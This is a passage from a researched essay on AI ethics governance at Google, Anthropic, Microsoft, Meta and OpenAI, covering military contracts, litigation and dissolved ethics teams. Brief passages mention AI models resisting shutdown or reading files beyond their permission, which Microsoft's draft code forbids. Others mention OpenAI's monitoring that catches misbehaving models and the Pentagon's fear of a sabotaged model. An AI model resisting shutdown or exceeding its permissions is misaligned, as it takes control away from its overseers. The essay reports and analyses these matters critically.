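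The second standard forbids untargeted profiling. Suppose an agency buys the phone locations of a million people and asks a model to score each of them as a possible threat. The company would have to refuse, even if the purchase was legal, because the agency had no prior reason to suspect those individuals. The agency could still investigate a named suspect, but it would need a judge's approval if that person was in the United States.

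A seven-member review body would examine contracts that involved either standard. Four members would be AI researchers at the company, two would come from the division that sells to governments, and one would be an independent expert. The chief scientist, who at Google was Jeff Dean, would appoint them. The body would normally have ten business days to report its finding, which the chief executive could override. If a majority of members stood by the finding, the body would record the override in a yearly report to all the company's AI staff. Management could change or abolish the body only after giving the same staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

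Turner had no power to impose anything on Google and assumed it would reject a body with a veto, so he cleverly tried to design one that would be embarrassing to ignore. That would have been an improvement on a contract that staff learned about from reporters. But Google would still have written the standard and could have changed it. It would also have controlled the findings. A company lawyer would have taken part in the deliberations so that people suing Google could not obtain the record, while Google could release it when that helped its defence.

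By Turner's account, he first took the proposal to Dean, over lunch on 17 March. He suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not reply at first. One then sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months. Turner asked the senior staff to recommend to Hassabis either for or against the proposal, and again heard nothing. A few weeks later Google signed with the Pentagon. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

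Turner is the only source for most of this, including the lunch, Hassabis's instruction, the silence that followed, and senior managers' assurances in March that Google would never sign such a deal. He avoids quoting private conversations and tells readers to take into account that they can't check his descriptions. Other parts have better support. The New York Times reported on a petition he organised, in which about 250 employees asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines, and Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

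The newspaper reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018 and its researchers had now sided with Anthropic in that brief. So employees could still make their company look like a risky supplier, even though they couldn't get it to adopt a rule.

Turner draws a harsher conclusion about the executives. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This inference is shaky. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his proposal, and it might have refused any binding limit whatever Dean said. Google might also have let Dean go. (Dean did leave in August to start a company, and nothing public connects his departure with the contract.)

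The contract is better evidence against relying on Hassabis's influence, since its reported terms contain no binding restriction on military uses. As Turner concedes, Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but it is hard to think of much worse terms that the Pentagon would have wanted.

Turner also thinks that Dean and Hassabis broke their 2018 pledge by staying. Someone could reply that failing to forbid autonomous weapons is different from supporting them, and no public evidence shows Gemini operating one. But the pledge ruled out supporting even the development of such weapons, and Google was now supplying a military that openly wanted to build them, under terms that left Google unable to object.

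### A review that did stop a weapons project

Google had turned down weapons work only a few weeks before the confrontation over Anthropic. On 11 February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let people direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, although its entry was among those that had advanced. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg.

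This is important evidence in Google's favour, because it happened a year after the company dropped its weapons exclusion. Reviewers apparently still persuaded Google to give up a military project without a written ban to cite. Unfortunately, Google explained the decision only vaguely. Had it refused openly, other suppliers and the public would have known where it drew the line.

But a review like this depends on knowing what the customer wants. The drone contest had an obvious purpose, so reviewers could object to it. An agreement for any lawful purpose covers uses that nobody at Google has heard of yet, and the Pentagon doesn't have to describe them later. Google could review the agreement thoroughly before signing and have nothing to review afterward. Withdrawing from a contest also carried less risk than defying the government in late February, when it had just threatened to cut a company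 off from all military business.

### Anthropic's refusal

That company was Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

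In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. He also said that existing law was never written to address the kinds of surveillance AI made possible, so a promise to act lawfully gave too little protection.

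These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The limits therefore depended heavily on the Pentagon keeping its word, as Google's would have. But Anthropic's terms prohibited the two uses outright, which the wording "should not" does not do.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

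Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that day and said it protected the same red lines, though some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

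Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep its own rule under severe pressure, though doing so can be expensive. Anthropic told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its filings.

Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing partly because the government still wanted its technology. A supplier with an ordinary product would have found it much harder to refuse. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with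 the company on it. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting unrestricted AI. The department says eight other companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, later signed agreements supporting all lawful uses. This is close to the case where "someone else will" make the sale, and it makes a lone refusal look futile. The outcome might have been different if Google had also refused in February, because the Pentagon would have lost two of its strongest possible suppliers at once. Turner had hoped for such a coalition, but he expected Elon Musk's xAI to accept the terms regardless.

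Anthropic's limits also covered only a small part of the problem. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that red lines against fully autonomous weapons set a remarkably low bar and distract from tools that help people select and prioritise targets. Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could presumably help prepare a list of targets if people made the final decisions. Turner's first standard is stricter because it requires that those people have time to think.

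### Two courts and two supply-chain laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The dispute was over whether it could also punish Anthropic.

On 27 August Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, although the Pentagon had warned that the company might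 disable Claude during a battle. The government had also backed away from its claim about secret access.

The government's complaint about control was more reasonable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the military called to ask permission in real time, a condition that a commander would understandably dislike. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason to choose a different supplier, but it only weakly justifies telling the supplier's other customers to drop it.

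The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks.

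The finding that Anthropic can't touch an installed model doesn't resolve Katsas's concern, because any manipulation of the design would happen before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests can miss things. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas also worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That objection applies equally to Gemini and every other large model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so the only difference is that the government distrusts Anthropic.

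Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

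### When the government is the customer

Critics of company-set standards usually want the state to write the rules instead, but in this dispute a government department used its powers over contracts and security to push companies to weaken their own rules. A standard can be independent of the seller and still be controlled by the customer whose conduct it is meant to limit. A rule about mass surveillance by the government needs some independence from the officials who would conduct the surveillance.

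The Pentagon appeals to democracy, arguing that voters chose the president and nobody elected Amodei or Pichai. If companies could veto military decisions, a few executives would have a power that most people would not want them to have. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument works well for questions of strategy or which weapons the country should own, but less well for surveillance of Americans, because limits on surveillance protect voters from the government they elected.

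A promise of "lawful" use is also less reassuring when the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Turner points to American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon insisted were legal but independent experts described as possible war crimes. His framework would therefore have required the government to show the company its legal analysis of sensitive uses. That may be too much to expect for classified operations, but without it, a company that agrees to lawful use has to accept whatever the department's lawyers approve.

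One federal court protected Anthropic from punishment, while another deferred to the Pentagon. Congress could settle the matter by passing limits that bind the military and all its suppliers, so that no company would lose a contract to a less scrupulous competitor. Under Turner's proposal, the company could retire its own standards once Congress had passed substantial legislation on the same uses.

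The courts have been deciding how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its demands. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon and the companies willing to sell to it will make that judgment.

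## Ethics staff beside product teams at Microsoft and Meta

Most decisions that ethics staff try to influence are much smaller than a Pentagon contract. They concern a feature, a test result or a launch date, and outsiders rarely hear about them. These decisions are easiest to study at Microsoft, because it has published its internal rules and journalists obtained a recording of a meeting about cuts to one of its ethics teams.

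By 2020, three bodies at Microsoft shared the company's AI ethics work. A committee called Aether advised senior executives. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's internal standard and reviewed sensitive uses, and a team called Ethics and Society helped designers apply Microsoft's principles to products.

### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether ("AI and ethics in engineering and research") committee in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, an Aether working group proposed the criteria for a "sensitive" use of AI in 2017, and Microsoft has barely changed them since. Aether ran the first reviews under these criteria. When a case raised a new question, it asked senior executives for input, often giving them several options and the drawbacks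 of each.

In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI and handed the reviews over to it. Since then the committee has only advised, sometimes early enough to be useful. Its experts studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before either became generally available. This is a favourable account from Horvitz, who has chaired Aether since its founding, and the page doesn't list what the teams changed as a result.

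The Office has more authority. Its head, Natasha Crampton, was previously Aether's chief counsel. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an earlier version of the review process, in which an employee submitted a case through a central form. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague with extra responsibility for these questions, then gathered the facts and looked for a similar case that reviewers had already decided. Only new or difficult cases went to the specialists. Reusing earlier decisions saves time, but it can also repeat an early mistake in every similar case.

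### What the internal standard required

Microsoft released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The standard required every team building an AI system to complete an impact assessment describing what the system was for and whom it might affect. The team needed approval from its own organisation's reviewers before development started. It had to update the assessment at least once a year, and before adding a new use or moving to a new release stage.

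A team that found it was building something sensitive had to report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the review. The Office also kept a list of restricted uses with their own rules. In these cases it could tell a product team what to do.

For other systems, the standard gave product teams much more freedom. Each team wrote its own "Responsible Release Criteria", the results its system should achieve in testing. If a system missed its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team had to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed", but the rule did not require the team to delay the release.

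Suppose a team building speech-recognition software sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference in error rates between any two groups of speakers, then measures a difference of 9. Under the standard's fairness rules, it must reconsider the design, record any "justifiable factors" such as background noise, and tell customers about the remaining difference. A team with a deadline could follow every step and still launch, though a conscientious team would probably postpone.

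The rules were stricter when evidence showed that a system was unfit for one of its intended uses. The team then had to fix the problem, discontinue the system, or stop advertising that use and warn existing customers.

### The retirement of emotion recognition

This requirement helped end features Microsoft was already selling. Its Azure Face service analysed photographs of people for other companies' software, and could infer their emotions, age and gender. In a post accompanying the standard, Microsoft (2022) said it would retire these features to comply with the new rules. Experts inside and outside the company had concerns about privacy, and had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are and that the same expression can mean different things in different places.

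Withdrawing an existing feature is better evidence that a standard works than any number of completed assessments. But Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition was narrower than some press coverage implied. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft had promised to end "open-ended API access", meaning access for any customer's software. That left room for emotion recognition in more limited settings.

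Microsoft also refused a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft called that use "premature". The company chooses which refusals to publicise, so outsiders can't tell whether they are typical. Microsoft reports that its Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. The 450 or so in the latest year are nearly twice the earlier yearly average.

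In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-recognition software from several technology companies made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft admitted that its testing had not covered enough kinds of speech, hired a sociolinguist and collected more data. It then wrote this approach into the standard's fairness requirements. Microsoft deserves credit for learning from the study, but its internal checks had missed a large problem that researchers could find without access to its systems.

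### The closure of Ethics and Society

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked with the people who designed the products. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and proposed rules where none existed. It also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product could hurt someone. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

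In October 2022 a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, attributed the reorganisation to "very very high" pressure from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. He declined but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

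Speed is a more plausible motive for the closure than saving money. Montgomery had already given speed as the reason for the October cut, and Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, but seven salaries were a trivial saving for a company that had invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

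One of the team's last projects shows how little power it had to require changes. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's technology to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking living artists' names, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

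Both accounts may be accurate, because the company could have made other changes. The memo's writers cared about artists who had never agreed to let anyone train a model on their work, but they warned executives about "brand damage" and bad publicity for Microsoft, evidently because they thought this argument was more likely to succeed.

Microsoft responded to the criticism by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) also reported this defence. The statement included no numbers, but the claim is believable. Microsoft had moved most of the staff who left the team in October to other parts of the company, and Platformer counted three groups that still worked on responsible AI after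 the closure.

The reply doesn't address the employees' main complaint, that nobody would now have the job of turning general principles into particular designs. Montgomery answered that product teams would do this themselves. This involves the same trade-off as Google's 2024 move of responsibility teams into Google DeepMind. The staff see designs earlier, but their managers have launch dates to meet. A central team can at least compare several products and notice a mistake common to all of them.

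### The 2026 standard and the draft code

Microsoft's current arrangement puts very senior people in charge. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott jointly lead its Responsible AI Council, which includes corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Scott has the authority to make engineers comply, which Ethics and Society lacked, but he is also one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure to move fast. The programme's leaders also report regularly to a committee of Microsoft's board, the only part of this structure that doesn't answer to the chief executive.

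According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the latest version of the standard has core requirements that always apply and further requirements for particular situations, which the company can update more quickly. One new set of rules covers chatbots that remember their users and hold open-ended conversations. Product teams have to prevent these chatbots from behaving as if they were human and help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Google DeepMind's researchers had warned about both problems in their 2024 paper on AI assistants, so at least some of the concerns that ethics researchers publish later appear in a competitor's rules, whether or not Microsoft got them from that paper.

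In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets out how its models should behave. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to get around the rules. For example, an agent that can't finish a report without opening files it has no permission to read should leave the report unfinished.

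This order of priorities is clear, and a tester could check whether a model follows it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft wrote the code and can change it, including the ranking. The code also covers only the models Microsoft builds itself, while some of its applications run on other companies' models.

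### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta went further than Microsoft in moving ethics staff into product work. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had also broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to the AI infrastructure team. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The move probably gave them better access to the models, but they no longer had a manager whose main job was responsible AI.

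### How deadlines, metrics and reorganisations weaken ethics work

Interview studies suggest that the problems at Microsoft are common. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, though four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. One of the study's researchers worked for Google. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, all of whom had worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, around the time Microsoft closed its team.

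Few people in Ali and colleagues' study described open hostility from coworkers, who were usually friendly and said they wanted to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Executives set these dates partly to please investors, and product managers controlled the time and money for meeting them. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when the only choices left were a rushed fix or a delay. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

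Performance metrics are a less visible obstacle. Many companies judge teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and an employee's promotion can depend on them. An intern whom the researchers call James worked at a company that made its money by keeping people engaged. His team wanted to reduce harm by slowing down some activity on the platform. To persuade managers, it had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, but James never saw strong enough evidence of this.

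It is unreasonable to require quick, measurable proof that a safeguard prevents harm. A company can measure within days how much engagement it loses when it adds a warning or a delay, but the harm that the safeguard prevents may take years to appear and may affect people who don't use the product. If managers act only on effects they can measure quickly, they will reject many good safeguards without deciding that the harm is acceptable.

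Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness would ask what score they needed, perhaps 80 or 85 percent, and the ethics staff often had no answer. The law didn't set a threshold, and choosing one means deciding how much worse a product may work for some people than for others. Some companies also lacked the data to measure fairness between groups. One social media company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study did not know its users' race or gender, so its ethics team tried to reduce differences in experience among individual users. This ingenious approach could still miss a small group for whom the product works especially badly.

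Frequent reorganisations undo the progress that ethics staff make. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Such changes disrupt any employee's work, but ethics staff suffer more. Engineers with a new manager still have a product to build, while ethics staff depend on personal relationships and may have to start again with a product team that has never heard of them.

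Ethics staff depend on relationships because most of them can't give orders. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues, "We had no actual responsibility for any product." That person's team had to find product teams willing to work with it, often ones whose members already took an interest in ethics, so the most help may have gone to the teams that needed it least. A director in Ali and colleagues' study, who had no ethics role, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

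### Who takes the risk of speaking up

When a company has no required procedure for stopping a harmful product, somebody has to volunteer to object, and Ali and colleagues found that this puts the risk on individuals. A man they call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work and later left it. He realised that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become an unprotected whistleblower. He also thought that companies often expected junior people to tell a team to cancel its launch, even though they were too junior for such decisions.

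Several interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned what had happened to Timnit Gebru at Google. A Black woman who had worked at several technology companies said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work. They therefore felt more obliged to speak up, but had to do so very politely in meetings where others could be rude.

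A formal procedure can take some of this pressure off individuals. When the rules require a review, a reviewer who reports a problem is doing an assigned job and needs less courage to do it. Microsoft also revised its whistleblower policy in the year to mid-2026 to cover concerns about AI. The company says it wants employees to feel confident about reporting these concerns. This would be easier to judge if it published how many reports it received and what it did about them.

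### What helped, and what it left out

Ethics staff had more success when they joined a project early. Interviewees described good experiences with reviews at the design stage, when a suggestion could still influence the product without delaying it. A small minority worked at companies that, much like Microsoft, required an impact assessment at the start and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly approved of this process. Some had doubts about checklists, but thought even a checklist could bring in an expert who would ask better questions.

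Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams had more lasting influence when they built their tests into software that every product team already used, or made documentation a condition of release. An automated test runs whether or not an engineer likes the person who wrote it, and it can survive a reorganisation.

Many ethics staff also changed how they talked to product teams. In Ali and colleagues' study, a doctoral student called Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Others pointed to upcoming laws. Both arguments worked, but Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that they produce only a "minimum viable ethics", a play on the business term for the simplest version of a product a company can launch. Staff can fix problems that make a product worse or might break a law, but they have much more trouble with harms that are legal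 and profitable.

An ethics worker can argue for fixing speech recognition that fails Black customers on the grounds that it is a bad product. But Bing Image Creator worked better for its users when it could imitate a living artist, so quality was a reason to allow imitation, and the Ethics and Society team had to appeal to Microsoft's reputation instead. Arguing from quality is also useless when the right advice is to leave AI out of a feature altogether, a situation several people in Ali and colleagues' study said they had encountered.

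Interviewees in that study agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, particularly if it came with fines. They also wanted it to specify, for example, how large a difference in accuracy between groups is acceptable. Some worried about crude rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

### Whether competition is the cause

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and defines "ethics suppression" as a situation in which formal oversight exists but has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, it can happen at a company whose leaders sincerely support ethics. Frimpong blames much of it on competition, which shortens the time for review, strengthens the people who want to launch, and makes it harder for objections to reach someone who can act on them.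 Frimpong recommends minimum testing periods and review bodies with the power to delay a release.

This is a good description of what Montgomery told the Microsoft team, but the study can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics. Without a company under little competitive pressure for comparison, there is no way to tell whether ethics staff have more influence at such companies. They might struggle there too, since a monopolist also wants to launch products on time.

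Frimpong worked alone from public documents and interviewed nobody. The study finds less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but it omits the closure of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team, both of which would have supported its argument. The recording of Montgomery is stronger evidence about competition than anything in the study's comparison, because Montgomery, an executive, was explaining a decision to the people it affected and presumably did not expect the public to hear it.

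### The people who agree to be interviewed

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who accepted may differ from those who refused in ways that affect the results.

In a hypothetical group of 150 ethics workers, 50 are frustrated and 100 are content. If 30 percent of the frustrated workers agree to talk but only 10 percent of the content ones do, researchers will interview 15 frustrated people and 10 content ones. Frustrated workers will then make up 60 percent of the sample but only a third of the whole group. The bias could also go the other way, because people who have seen the most serious problems may have signed the strictest confidentiality agreements or may be too frightened to talk.

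Both research teams also recruited by asking interviewees to suggest other people, who are likely to be friends with similar views. AI ethics is a small profession, so some of the same people may have spoken to both teams, which makes the agreement between the two studies somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The interviews are good evidence that deadlines and reorganisations can defeat ethics work, and of how this happens, but poor evidence of how often it does.

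The wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. At least 130 included participants from the United States, and nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. However, they concluded that support for this work is still uneven, which is not a favorable finding for Microsoft. They call for researchers to spend longer inside companies and follow projects over time.

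Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. Six acquaintances can't represent an industry, but asking the people ethics staff are supposed to influence is a sensible way to avoid relying only on ethics staff who agree to be interviewed.

Microsoft could provide much better evidence from its 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions. For each one, it presumably knows what the product team proposed, what the reviewers asked for and what the company released. It could publish how many proposals the reviewers refused, changed or approved as submitted, without naming any customers.

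## OpenAI's safety and policy teams, created and dissolved

Microsoft defended the closure of its Ethics and Society team by saying that other parts of the company would carry on the work. OpenAI has given a similar explanation several times. Between May 2024 and early 2026 it dissolved three teams that worked on the dangers of AI or on the company's duty to the public. It also moved its economists, who had belonged to one of those teams, to a new manager.

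| Team | Task | Promised resources | Lifespan | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learn to control AI much smarter than people | 20 percent of the computing power secured by July 2023 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Spread the work across its research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | No public figure | Until October 2024 | Moved staff to other teams |
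| Mission Alignment | Explain OpenAI's mission and help the company follow it | No public figure | September 2024 to early 2026 | Moved seven staff to other teams |
| Economic research | Study AI's effects on jobs and the economy | No public figure | Still existed after the 2025 departures | Put it under a new chief economist in 2024 |

### Superalignment and the 20 percent pledge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of making very intelligent AI do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". The promise was unusually specific for a safety team, which needs the same scarce chips that the company uses to train and run its products.

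The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 three years later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20 percent of the total to 2 percent without breaking the promise. But the team apparently didn't get even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people who knew how the team worked, that the team never got close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

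Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that OpenAI had much more to do. The company said it was integrating the team more deeply into its other research.

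In August 2026, OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is the same percentage it had pledged to Superalignment, but the monitoring doesn't fulfil the pledge, because it catches models that misbehave and Superalignment was supposed to find out how to build models that wouldn't.

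### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the economists

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close. He wrote that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely than OpenAI's review process allowed. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry. His staff joined other teams, and some of their projects went to the Mission Alignment team, formed a month earlier.

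OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* confirmed in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as "chief futurist", studying how AI will change the world.

dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the team as a support unit that had explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, and said the whole company now did this work. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that the team was also supposed to make sure that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission. OpenAI lost little by closing the team if it was only a support unit, but lost more if it also checked operations, because employees with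 other jobs are unlikely to do much checking of their own employer.

At least two of the economists had left by December 2025, partly over OpenAI's reluctance to publish research on economic harm, according to Wired. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that because OpenAI was releasing the technology, it should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. His reasoning supports building solutions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would hold back a finding about lost jobs. OpenAI said that its economic research was rigorous and that the team's scope had grown.

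### How to tell dispersal from abandonment

A company can say that it has distributed a team's work across other teams whether or not anyone is still doing that work. For example, if it moves 30 full-time safety researchers into product teams, where each spends a tenth of the week on their earlier safety research, it can truthfully say that all 30 still work on safety. Their combined effort, however, has fallen to the equivalent of three full-time researchers.

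OpenAI could show that it had dispersed a team's work by publishing the hours and computing power used for that work before and after the team closed. It could name the person now responsible for each of the team's projects and say which projects that person had finished or dropped. It would also matter whether someone could still raise the team's objections with the people who approve launches.

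For Superalignment, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI continued alignment research. In December 2024, for example, it published "deliberative alignment", a method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. But John Schulman, who took over responsibility for alignment from Leike, followed him to Anthropic within three months, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment.

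The team's original four-year deadline is July 2027. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm while developing its models, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The team might well have missed its target even with all the promised computing power, since nobody else has solved the problem. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, whose work was largely internal advice.

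### How OpenAI writes about ethics and safety

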